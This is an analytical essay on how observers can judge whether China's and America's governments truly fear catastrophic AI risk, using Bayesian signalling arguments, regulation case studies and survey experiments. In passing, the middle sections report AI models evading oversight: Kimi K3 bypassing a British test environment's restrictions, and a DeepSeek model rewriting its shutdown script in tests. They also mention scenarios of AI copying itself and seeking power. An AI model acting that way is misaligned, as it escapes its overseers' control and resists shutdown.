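### Concerned and ambitious

These inferences fail if a leader is both concerned and ambitious. If it sees a 5% chance of losing control, domination is still worth 32 to it, using the same values of 60 and 500. Under threat of attack, it would pay up to 72 for the safety programme, almost the same as the 75 that an unconcerned leader would pay. The rival could not tell the two kinds of leader apart by their spending, and would have reason to fear both.

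Aschenbrenner's proposal for the United States is the best-known example of this position. As Rendall and colleagues describe it, he wanted the country to compete fiercely for the lead, partly so that it could use some of that lead to make AI safe. A government that believed this would think that giving up the most powerful systems makes the world more dangerous, because a less careful rival would build them first. If it thought this danger was worse than war, it would refuse to give them up even under threat of attack. It would be wrong to take that refusal as proof that the government was unconcerned about AI risk.

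Rendall and colleagues object that the plan depends on China not attacking first, and on an American government that cares about safety once it is ahead. They say the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be under control. Even an unconcerned government can promise to use its lead for safety later. Slowing a release or moving researchers to safety work while the lead is still small would be better evidence of concern, because the government would give up part of its advantage now.

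Conversely, a lack of ambition is only weak evidence of concern. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or behave as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. China's leaders might be holding back out of fear, but they might also doubt that superintelligence is coming, in which case they would neither want it nor fear it. If 60% of concerned governments and 50% of unconcerned ones would behave this way, the behaviour raises the probability of concern from 0.4 to only about 0.44.

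### When fear leads to restraint

Even a leading state with no wish to dominate may race if it thinks its restraint would not prevent a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race in which a disaster would hit every state equally, whichever one caused it. Suppose a rival is certain to build a dangerous system if the leader does not, and the chance of losing control is 20% either way. In the other 80% of cases, the leader gains 60 by building the system first and loses 100 by waiting. Racing is therefore better by 0.8 × 160 = 128, whether the disaster would cost 500 or 5 million. Because the cost of the disaster cancels out, a government's choice does not depend on how much it fears one.

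Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful result because they assume that a careful winner prevents the disaster. In their model, two states each choose between racing towards superintelligence, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if they win, and pausing to make it safe, which lowers their chance of winning. The following thresholds, calculated from their formulas for a winner-takes-all race, show how bad losing control must seem, as a multiple of the value of winning safely, before a state pauses. In these calculations, the leading state has a 73% chance of winning if both make the same choice.

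| State's position | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Level | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Behind | 2.8 | 13.4 |

If two evenly matched states both put the cost at 5, they will either both pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) likewise describes the problem as one of trust, since both sides would be better off cooperating. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a different model and finds that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived costs exceed the benefit of being first, but that countries may still accelerate.

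The thresholds also depend heavily on a state's position. If two governments both put the cost at 6 and their rivals are racing, the one ahead will pause and the one behind will race. Pausing would therefore be stronger evidence of concern from a state that is behind than from the leader, and racing would be weaker evidence of unconcern.

Tan argues that his result differs from that of Abraham and colleagues partly because they model a choice made before the race begins, while he models one made when it is already under way. If he is right, observers can infer less about a state's concern from its conduct as a race speeds up. They would learn more from what governments do while those governments still think slowing down could change the outcome.

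### Why uncertainty helps

The worst case in Patell and Guest's model requires a rival that is certain the leader will gain a decisive advantage. They argue that real rivals are much less sure. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy a rival's sovereignty. It may also expect the advantage to be temporary. A signal then only has to reduce the rival's fear below the level at which it would attack.

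Suppose the rival sees a 30% chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50% chance that the United States will get it first. The rival then has a 15% chance of facing a dominant United States. With the earlier costs of 10 and 100, it will attack only if it thinks the probability that the United States is aggressive is above about 67%. If it starts at 75%, evidence that is twice as likely from a restrained state as from an aggressive one lowers that to 60%, which is enough to prevent an attack. If the United States were certain to get the advantage, the probability would have to fall to 10%, which would take evidence 27 times as likely from a restrained state.

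Sunk costs fail as a signal of restraint even when a state is unsure of gaining the prize. With a 15% chance of gaining it, an aggressive state would accept a sunk cost of up to 19 to avoid an attack, compared with 10 for a restrained one. Evidence of restraint has to come from acts that an aggressive state would find more awkward than a restrained one would. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with long records of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. They think none of these measures would be enough alone, but several together might be.

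This uncertainty may not last. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage warns that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, and that a state might feel compelled to strike on incomplete information. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either superpower would go to war over a rival's apparently harmless research, but think war would become more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Suppose the United States' rival came to believe there was a 90% chance that a decisive advantage was possible and a 90% chance that the United States would get it. To reassure the rival, the evidence would then have to be about 21 times as likely to come from a restrained state as from an unrestrained one. Reassurance that would have been enough a year earlier would fail, even if American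 intentions had not changed.

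## What else could explain a state's AI safety measures?

A government may adopt an AI safety measure because the measure serves another purpose, without fearing catastrophe or trying to deceive anyone.

Suppose the probability that a government is concerned starts at 0.4, and 90% of concerned governments would pass a law making developers register and test their AI models. Only 10% of unconcerned governments with no interest in censorship would pass it, because most would see little point in it. But 95% of unconcerned governments that censor the internet would pass it, because they would find the register useful for censorship. With these invented numbers, passing the law raises the probability that a government is concerned to 0.86 if it has no interest in censorship. If it does censor the internet, the probability falls slightly, to 0.39.

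A censoring government may want both to control speech and to prevent catastrophe, so an observer would need other evidence to tell whether it is concerned about catastrophic risk.

### Political control and consumer protection

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer generative AI to the public if it could influence opinion. The tests come from the Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service, published in 2024 by TC260, the Chinese standards body. It is formally a standard, not a law, but regulators use it to decide whether to approve a service, so companies have to treat it as mandatory.

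China's security standard for generative AI lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and inaccuracy. Companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The list doesn't include loss of control or help with weapons of mass destruction. The 2024 text requires companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to misuse for biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no pass mark for either.

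The scope of the rules also points to political control. They apply to services for the public in China, so they exempt models that a company builds only for its own use. That exemption makes sense if the aim is to control what citizens read. A government worried about catastrophe would want to test internal models too, because they could escape or help someone design a weapon before the public had used them.

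Another check is which failures regulators tolerate. In late 2025 the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, used a simple trick to get accurate instructions for producing anthrax and explosives from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. OpenAI had blocked the same trick long before. Both Chinese companies operate under China's content rules, so regulators evidently could have demanded safeguards that closed this gap, but had not.

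Ordinary consumer protection explains other Chinese measures. In July 2026 China introduced rules on AI ethics, AI agents and chatbots that imitate people. *China's new AI rules* (Zhao) sums up their principle as AI that assists people and doesn't harm, deceive or exploit them. The same month, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported on a state-led safety benchmark that covers problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

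The conditions that trigger a rule help to show whether it is motivated by consumer protection or fear of catastrophe. A companion chatbot with ten million lonely users is a serious consumer problem but poses little catastrophic risk. An unreleased model with expert knowledge of viruses poses a serious catastrophic risk even though the public can't use it. Consumer rules therefore tend to depend on how many people use a product or how old they are, while rules against catastrophe should depend on what the model can do.

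### Industrial policy

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, Xie and Huang (2026) reported the commerce ministry's explanation that such tools could endanger humanity's common security if non-state groups obtained them, and that AI must always stay under human control.

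But the same list covers solar panel manufacturing and cell therapy. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Chinese analysts said such updates were necessary to protect national security and stop core technologies from leaving the country.

An observer can distinguish the two motives by asking whether each control covers technology that is dangerous or commercially valuable. A ban on exporting malware generators suggests concern about danger, since few legitimate exporters would lose business, while restrictions on solar technology suggest a commercial motive. The package is therefore some evidence of concern about misuse, but much weaker evidence than its 23 AI items would suggest.

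The treatment of open-source AI fits industrial policy better. The ministry promised almost automatic licences for companies that export AI technology by publishing it. A government that feared misuse by non-state groups should worry more about a file that anyone can download than about a sale to one foreign company. Days later, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said companies could continue commercialising "as usual", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026).

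### Leadership and rivalry

A government that mainly wants diplomatic leadership would prefer safety agreements that it hosts, and would do more when foreigners are watching. A government concerned about catastrophic risk would also act at home, even when that wins it no praise. The evidence that China is seeking leadership is mixed. It stayed out of the Paris Call in 2026 while promoting its own AI organisation in Shanghai, but the burden of signing could also explain why it didn't join. The China Media Project notes that China's 2017 AI plan named higher international status as the main benefit of the technology, ahead of security and economic growth.

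A government that wants to slow a competitor will favour limits on the competitor and be vague about limits on itself. In September 2026, China's minister of state security warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten Chinese infrastructure, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A month earlier, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had bypassed the restrictions of a British test environment. A warning about Kimi K3 would have been better evidence of concern, because acting on it would have burdened a Chinese company.

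Still, a wish to slow America poorly explains China's overall conduct. If Beijing were invoking the dangers of AI for that purpose, it should have welcomed Anthropic's call for a slowdown that month. Instead, the state-run Global Times attacked the call as a "Cold War" tactic.

American warnings about Chinese AI deserve the same scrutiny. In a November report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the chairmen of two congressional committees described open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, as part of a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. They said the risks were growing as the models became more capable. Their first set of recommendations was for building an American alternative. Supporting the same limits on an equally dangerous American open-weight model would be evidence that they are concerned about the danger itself.

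### Chip controls

Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips. If China trains fewer powerful models as a result, the slower pace isn't evidence that its government is concerned about catastrophic risk, because the government didn't choose to slow down.

Suppose a concerned Chinese government would like its companies to train six very large models a year, and an unconcerned one would like ten, but the companies have chips for only four. Both governments will allow four. If the companies had enough chips for eight, the concerned government would stop at six and the unconcerned one would allow all eight. An observer can therefore learn something about China's concern from how it responds when chips become easier to get, or from capacity it deliberately leaves idle.

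Shortage also weakens promises. A government whose companies can't train more than four models gives up nothing by offering a limit of four.

China's open release of AI models is harder to interpret for the same reason. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it lacked computing power, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. It still planned to publish the model, which would let other organisations run it on their own chips. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) also mentions limited access to chips as one reason open release suits Chinese start-ups. A chip shortage can therefore make China look cautious because it trains less, and reckless because it publishes its models, whatever its leaders think of the danger.

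### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China deals most directly with catastrophic AI risk in its AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 has revised the framework every year since 2024 under the guidance of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Version 2.0 appeared in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the framework as non-binding guidance that could lead to standards or regulations. The table compares it with other Chinese rules.

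| Danger | What developers should do | Status | Known enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI spreads knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or missiles | Keep sensitive material out of training data | Framework 2.0, voluntary | None |
| People lose control of AI | Leave final decisions to humans; build circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations | Framework 2.0, voluntary | None |
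| AI agents act improperly | Improve the ability to detect, block and recover from it | Joint guidelines, May 2026 | None |
| AI produces forbidden political content | Pass the tests described above | Mandatory in practice | Regulators have withheld approval |
| People mistake AI content for real | Label it | Mandatory | Sanctions in 2026 |

In 2026 the regulator sanctioned the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI over labelling, according to Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026). China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also attributes the year's tougher enforcement to labelling requirements and rules for particular sectors.

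Framework 2.0 goes well beyond the usual calls for human control. Reuters reported that it describes a sudden leap in AI's intelligence, after which a system might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. Sheehan and Singer judge that the framework is mainly for a Chinese audience, which makes this scenario better evidence of concern than a speech to foreigners would be. The regulator launched it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than waiting a week for the United Nations General Assembly, and an earlier version had already led to Chinese technical standards. However, both versions came with an official English translation.

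The framework is weaker on open models. It acknowledges that criminals could turn them into "malicious models", but Sheehan and Singer find its remedy unsatisfying, because it amounts to better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another.

An observer can learn more from which parts of the framework become binding than from which dangers it includes. TC260 drafted a plan for new standards four months after the framework's first version, and by October 2025 the government had put some of the labelling standards into effect, but not the provisions on weapons and loss of control. Labelling is easier to specify and test than loss of control, so the fact that it came first is only moderate evidence of the regulator's priorities.

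Version 3.0 replaced version 2.0 in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that around the launch, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's technical centre, said regular professional testing of AI guardrails, poisoned training data and back doors in open-source components was still lacking. His admission is more believable because it was awkward to make through state media, although a testing centre also has an interest in more testing.

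### Whose concern is it?

The regulator's experts have given different reasons for Framework 2.0. China Daily (2025) reports that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote, in a commentary on the regulator's website, that the framework was meant to protect humanity's long-term survival, among other things. According to another official expert commentary, quoted by the China Media Project, the framework would help to "gain international trust" and prepare the way for Chinese AI to expand abroad.

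Both commentators may be sincere. A state's leaders, ministries, scientists and companies have different fears and interests, so a document that many of them helped write can serve several purposes. Scientists may simply be frightened, while the internet regulator gains authority if AI safety becomes its responsibility, and the commerce ministry wants exports.

A subordinate's act is evidence about the national leadership if the leaders ordered or rewarded it, or if they knew about it, could have stopped it, and would probably have done so if they were unconcerned. Leaders reveal very little when they merely tolerate a precaution that has no downside for them.

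The following calculation shows how much the subordinate's own motives matter. Suppose a company removes dangerous abilities from its AI model. Assume that concerned leaders would have pressed it to do so 30% of the time and unconcerned leaders 10% of the time, and that a company always gives in to pressure. The starting probability that the leaders are concerned is again 0.4.

| Chance that the company would act without pressure | Chance it acts if leaders are concerned | Chance it acts if they are not | Probability of concern after it acts |
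|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 91% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 65% | 55% | 0.44 |
| 5% | 33.5% | 14.5% | 0.61 |

If an observer found the leaders' written order, the company's own motives would no longer matter, and the probability would rise to 0.67.

### Moonshot removes cyberattack data

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, made such a change to Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It removed cyber-related data from the model's training and said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On Moonshot's own hacking test, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions.

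Moonshot did sacrifice some capability, but only about a sixth of the improvement over its previous model, which had scored 33% according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model it released was still much better at hacking than the previous one.

China had proposed its export controls on AI hacking tools only a week earlier. Moonshot must have made its decision before the draft appeared, because it had to filter the data and train the model first. But it could have known that controls were coming, so Beijing could still have influenced the decision. Officials had discussed limits on overseas access to China's best models with several AI companies by July, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

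Moonshot also had its own reasons to act. Foreign customers might avoid a model known for hacking, and the incident in the British test environment had already brought the company bad publicity. If Moonshot had a 50% chance of acting without pressure, its decision raises the probability that China's leaders are concerned to only 0.44. The draft export ban on malware generators is better evidence about the government, because ministries wrote it.

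DeepSeek's risk policy of 3 December 2026 raises the same question. The company named loss of control as one of four main risks and said it would test models without the filters that protect its online service if it intended to release them openly. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety group, had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

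DeepSeek sorts its models into three levels by comparing them with competitors' models (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). A model less capable in a risk area than the strongest open-weight model needs only to pass the usual safety assessment. One that matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model also needs approval from an internal committee. Models that match the best closed ones face the strictest conditions. A weakness of this approach is that the threshold for extra scrutiny rises whenever a competitor publishes a more dangerous model. Liu also doubts whether companies will keep such promises when money is at stake. If regulators made the policy compulsory and penalised DeepSeek for breaking it, observers would learn something about the state.

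### California, New York and Washington

American state laws show the opposite problem, because the national leadership can't simply stop them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It deals directly with catastrophe, which it defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes that include weapons, cyberattacks and a model evading its developer's control. Mills gives the maximum penalty as $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires safety frameworks, as well as incident reports within 72 hours.

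Neither a wish to censor nor ordinary consumer protection would readily lead a state to pass these laws. Industrial policy would be a reason not to pass them, especially in California, where several of the largest developers are based. The laws are therefore good evidence that legislators in the two states are concerned. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 before signing SB 53 a year later, which suggests that his concern has limits.

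The laws are almost no evidence of whether President Trump is concerned, because he had no power to veto them. His response is more informative. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked for a proposed federal law that would override many of them, with an exception for child safety but none for catastrophic risk. That fits his later opposition to strong regulation. A concerned president might prefer one national rule to fifty state ones, but he would probably have proposed a national rule on catastrophic risk to replace the state laws he wanted to override.

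Even in Washington, not everyone shares the president's position. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on AI regulation by US states. A Chinese analyst who treated California's SB 53 as national policy would overestimate the president's concern. But the analyst should not look only at the president, because legislators who can pass laws without him may be more concerned than he is.

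An analyst in Washington can infer more from what Chinese companies do openly. Webster argues that Beijing could certainly have stopped DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot from publishing their models, so it must have considered the risk acceptable. The case meets the conditions of knowledge and power, but it shows only what leaders thought of those models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest leading models, so even concerned leaders might have let Moonshot publish it.

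### Records from inside a government

Internal instructions, budgets and enforcement records can show which people in a government are worried and whether anyone has to act on their concerns. An order to a regulator to block an unsafe model, or a budget for testing models' weapons knowledge as well as their political content, would be much better evidence of concern than a published framework.

Outsiders see few such records in a closed system, so failing to find one is weaker evidence that the government is unconcerned. Suppose 80% of concerned governments and 30% of unconcerned ones would issue a secret order on loss of control. Finding no order would lower the probability of concern from 0.4 to 0.20 if outsiders discover 90% of such orders, but only to 0.39 if they discover 10%.

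Discovering an order would raise the probability to 0.64 in either case, as long as leaks were equally likely from both kinds of government. In practice, officials choose much of what becomes public. A Chinese regulator may publicise labelling cases because it wants other companies to start labelling, and keep quiet about a model it blocked for helping with weapons. The United States has courts, congressional hearings and a freer press, but it can also classify the results of its most worrying tests.

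Public planning documents partly show what a state is worried about, because other officials have to prepare for what is in them. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside disasters such as earthquakes and epidemics. That is some evidence that planners expect serious harm from AI, although an "AI security incident" could also be a large data leak or a power grid failure.

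### Two readings of China

Those who think China is concerned can point to its regulators' steady progression. They described loss of control in 2024, expanded the scenario in 2025 and produced guidelines for AI agents in 2026. In November officials were preparing safety standards to cover AI from development to deployment, though with no timetable, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). China often moves from guidance to standards and then to binding rules, so on this view it wants binding rules but hasn't reached that stage yet. China's leaders have also had less reason to hurry than Washington, because the most dangerous models have been American.

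Sceptics can answer that China has shown how fast it regulates when its leaders care. It imposed binding rules on generative AI within a year of ChatGPT's release, and companies had to prove through tests that their models would avoid forbidden political subjects. Regulators could have added questions about anthrax to those tests. Instead, the state encourages companies to publish their models and, as the China Media Project notes, wants AI to reach 70% penetration of the economy and society within two years. Sheehan and Singer, who take the frameworks seriously, also conclude that China has given development more weight than risk in words and practice.

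The sceptics explain China's binding rules better, but its frameworks make more sense if China is concerned about catastrophic risk. Both views could be right if China's technical officials are worried and its top leaders are not yet worried enough to restrain a successful industry.

The lack of binding rules is stronger evidence that China's leaders are unconcerned if they think Chinese models are already dangerous. In that case, perhaps 35% of concerned leaderships and 80% of unconcerned ones would still have relied on voluntary guidance in late 2026, and the probability that the leaders are concerned falls from 0.4 to 0.23. If they think the danger is still some way off, 65% of concerned leaderships might have waited, and the probability falls only to 0.35. Waiting becomes harder to reconcile with concern as Chinese models catch up. Before filtering, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored nearly three times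 as high as its predecessor on Moonshot's hacking test.

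## Do people read costly signals as the theory says?

The calculations so far assume a receiver who knows roughly what each type of government would do and applies Bayes' rule correctly. Real receivers are officials, analysts and voters, who may overlook a costly signal or explain it away. Political scientists have tested how such people respond, mostly with surveys that describe an imaginary dispute.

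### How much cost adds to credibility

Quek tested his four kinds of costly signal on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. Every participant read that Country X was threatening war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. They also read what the threat cost X, on a scale from 0 ("costless") to 10 ("extremely costly"). Quek varied the kind of cost and its size (0, 2 or 10), and each participant saw only one version. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

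| Kind of cost | What participants read | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | X has paid and can't recover the money | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | X will pay only if it fails to carry out the threat | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | X will pay over time, whatever it does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | X has paid, and gets the money back if it carries out the threat | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

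Raising the cost from 0 to 10 made the threat more believable when the cost was sunk, tied-hands or reducible. With installment costs, believability rose by only 0.35 points, and a difference at least that large would appear about 15% of the time if the cost had no effect. Participants may have discounted money that X had yet to pay. If foreign governments do the same, they will discount most spending on AI safety, since it consists largely of future installments.

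These scores are a poor basis for ranking the four kinds of signal. At a cost of 0, the four threats differed only in wording, yet their average scores ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, a bigger difference than a high sunk cost made. Reducible costs produced the largest rise partly because they started from the lowest score. At a cost of 10, threats with reducible costs were hardly more credible than those that tied hands.

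People also took free threats more seriously than a strict reading of the theory would suggest. Of the participants who read that X had sunk a cost of 0, 54% found the threat credible. In games Quek ran for an earlier paper, where players had something to gain or lose, free threats deterred 51% of recipients online and 56% in a laboratory.

### Why a small sacrifice may add nothing

For sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, a threat with a cost of 2 was no more credible than a free one. Credibility scores fell slightly, but chance could explain each fall, so it is safer to conclude that a small cost didn't help than that it backfired.

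Quek's earlier games gave similar results. Players with high resolve were more likely to pay 2 for a signal, as Fearon's model predicts, and in equilibrium the signal should have distinguished them from the rest. But contrary to the model, their opponents were just as likely to give way when the sender had paid nothing.

Fearon had suggested that a half-hearted signal might fail because it also shows that the state is unwilling to do more. Quek's participants knew that the scale went up to 10, so they could draw that conclusion about a state that paid 2. Spence's employer reasons in much the same way, and pays an applicant with too little education the same as one with none. Reducible costs were the exception, as a cost of 2 raised credibility by almost a full point. Quek's tentative explanation is that people can easily see why X would want its money back, however little it paid.

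A government that sets up a small AI safety programme to impress foreigners may therefore get no more credit than it would for a speech. China's AI safety association, which had no apparent budget of its own, and the thinly funded American center both have this weakness, because foreigners know that China and the United States could afford far more.

Real observers have no printed scale, though, so they have to work out what larger measure a government could have taken. Sometimes the next step up from a small programme is a moratorium. Choosing the small programme is then much weaker evidence that the government is unconcerned, because it had no moderate option.

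### Do experienced officials read signals differently?

Online surveys of Americans may not show how foreign ministers read signals. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon 2018) reports a survey experiment that compared decision-makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament, with the public. Both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved the two groups thought a state was. This result supports the theory and could have gone against it, since there had been little direct evidence that leaders understand costly signals at all.

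The leaders differed, however, in how credible they found the same signals. Their general outlook on foreign policy helped explain the differences, but their military and political experience did not. Putting more veterans on a panel that assesses China's concern about AI may therefore do little to settle the panel's disagreements. Knowing how hawkish the members were before they saw any evidence would be more useful.

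Other evidence suggests that the public is a fair guide to how officials respond. In 2022, Kertzer reviewed 162 pairs of experimental results, each pair from the same experiment run on political elites and on ordinary people, and concluded that political scientists had exaggerated the gap between the two groups.

But officials usually assess foreign governments in groups, and this seems to make them slower to change their minds. In an experiment that Kertzer and three co-authors published in October 2025, groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised it less in response to new information. First impressions may have mattered more to these groups than any later signal, costly or not. An intelligence committee that decided in 2023 that China's talk of AI safety was propaganda might need much more evidence to change its view than any one of its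 members would.

### Reading peaceful signals

A signal of concern about AI is closer to a reassurance than to a threat, and reassurance seems harder to convey. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) studied how Americans interpreted the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, in which Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for relief from sanctions. In two survey experiments, the people most likely to revise their beliefs were those who needed reassurance least, and the signal pushed Americans further apart.

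Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, the habit of accepting information that fits one's beliefs and finding fault with information that doesn't. Some of the polarisation could arise without any bias. Suppose two people both treat an act as four times as likely from a sincere state as from an insincere one. If one starts with a 0.05 probability that the state is sincere and the other with 0.4, they move to 0.17 and 0.73. The gap between them widens even though both have applied Bayes' rule correctly. People are biased when they judge the act by whether they like the conclusion. Mistrust doesn't need such a motive, since players in Yoder and Haynes's laboratory game were too pessimistic even though they were strangers with no prejudices about one another to protect.

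The experiment closest to the debate about China is in *Can Rising Powers Reassure?* (Powers and Strange, 2023). Its 813 participants, who worked at American think tanks and advocacy groups, read in 2021 about an unnamed country that was undemocratic, growing fast and likely to be much more powerful in 25 years. Some read that the country's foreign aid followed international best practice, and others that the aid mostly enriched local elites. Separately, some read that its leaders were satisfied with how the main international economic institutions were run, and others that they were demanding more power in those institutions.

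Good conduct generally reduced the sense of threat more than speeches expressing satisfaction did. But when the conduct was good, reassuring words could reduce it substantially further. A sample of 551 members of the public responded in much the same way. By analogy, Xi Jinping's statements about human control of AI would persuade more Americans if China also had binding tests for dangerous capabilities. Without such tests, repeating the statements is unlikely to help much.

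### Nine Soviet signals

Surveys can't show how governments respond to real signals. In *Getting Your Message Across*, a doctoral dissertation at Boston College, Bowen (2021) used archives to study how American officials judged nine Soviet attempts at reassurance during the Cold War.

| Kind of signal | Americans misjudged it | Americans judged it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control (tied hands) | Proposals of May 1955 | SALT I and SALT II talks |
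| Troop cuts (sunk costs) | 1956 | 1960 and 1988 |
| De-escalation | Austrian State Treaty, 1955; Basic Principles Agreement, 1972 | Helsinki Accords, 1975 |

American officials made at least one mistake with every kind of signal, so the kind of cost doesn't explain when they read signals correctly. Bowen argues that they looked at whether a signal put Soviet leaders' own political position at risk, and that they believed the signals that did and disbelieved the rest. A leader can usually make the population bear the consequences of a failed gesture. That is harder if the gesture goes against the interests of the army or other powerful people at home, who may turn on the leader if it fails. Gorbachev's troop cuts of 1988, made despite a hostile General Staff, are an obvious candidate for such a gesture.

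Nine cases can't prove this. Three of the four mistakes date from 1955 and 1956, so the Eisenhower administration may simply have been slow to adjust to the leaders who followed Stalin. Bowen considered whether officials' dispositions or face-to-face meetings explained the pattern better, but found support for political risk instead. An official who rightly doubts an insincere gesture has also judged it correctly, so the five correct judgments are not five cases of officials believing a gesture.

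Officials also watched for unintentional evidence. In March 1972, President Nixon's chief arms negotiator told him that the Soviet delegates were drinking less and keeping more normal hours. The two men discussed this as a sign that Moscow was serious. The delegates' behaviour was an index, as defined earlier, and it was costless for the Soviet Union.

If Bowen is right, spending public money is a poor way for a government to convince foreigners that it is worried about AI, because taxpayers bear the loss. An American president who backed binding limits that most of his own party opposed would run a visible political risk. Xi would find it harder to show such a risk, because he has so much power that few decisions about AI could threaten his position. If generals or provincial leaders did object to one, foreigners might never hear of it. A Chinese leader who was worried about AI could therefore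 fail Bowen's test because his position at home is secure, and American officials might disbelieve him for that reason alone.

### From threats of war to fear of a technology

Most of these experiments measure resolve, or whether a state will carry out a threat, but the results probably apply fairly well to whether a government will keep a promise about AI. For example, Quek's scores for reducible costs lend some support to a refundable deposit, since even a small one might persuade foreigners that a government would let inspectors in.

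These results are much weaker evidence about whether people can infer fear. Quek's participants only had to predict what Country X would do. Someone who sees a government pay for AI testing also has to work out why, and the possible reasons include cyber defence, prestige and control of political speech. People could respond to the cost as the theory predicts and still be wrong about the motive. A researcher could test this by describing a country that spends money on AI safety, varying the amount and the side benefits of the spending, and asking participants how worried the country's leaders are.

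The effects are also likely to be weaker outside a survey, because any real signal between Washington and Beijing comes with a great deal of context. Quek left out countries' names and histories to isolate the effect of cost. Kertzer and four colleagues repeated a range of survey experiments with different amounts of detail and reported in 2023 that added context weakened the effects.

AI poses a further difficulty because people don't agree on what good conduct looks like. Powers and Strange chose foreign aid because the major donors share a clear set of rules, and noted that information technology has no such accepted standard. Observers of AI policy disagree about whether publishing a powerful model is generous or reckless, so they may draw opposite conclusions from the same release.

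### Two observers and one Chinese law

Suppose China passed a law requiring developers to test their models for weapons knowledge and loss of control before release. Two Western observers agree that a concerned Chinese leadership would have an 80% chance of passing such a law. The first thinks the chance would be 20% for an unconcerned leadership, because industry would object. The second thinks it would be 64%, because the security services would welcome the extra powers. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4 for the first observer and 1.25 for the second. The table uses these invented numbers to show the probability, once the law has passed, that China's leaders are concerned.

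| Probability before the law | With a ratio of 4 | With a ratio of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

If both observers started at 0.4 and used ratios of 4 and 1.25, they would end at 0.73 and 0.45 after seeing the law. If an optimist who starts at 0.6 uses the ratio of 4 and a pessimist who starts at 0.2 uses 1.25, they end at 0.86 and 0.24. The gap between them grows from 0.40 to 0.62, even though both can say they took the evidence into account.

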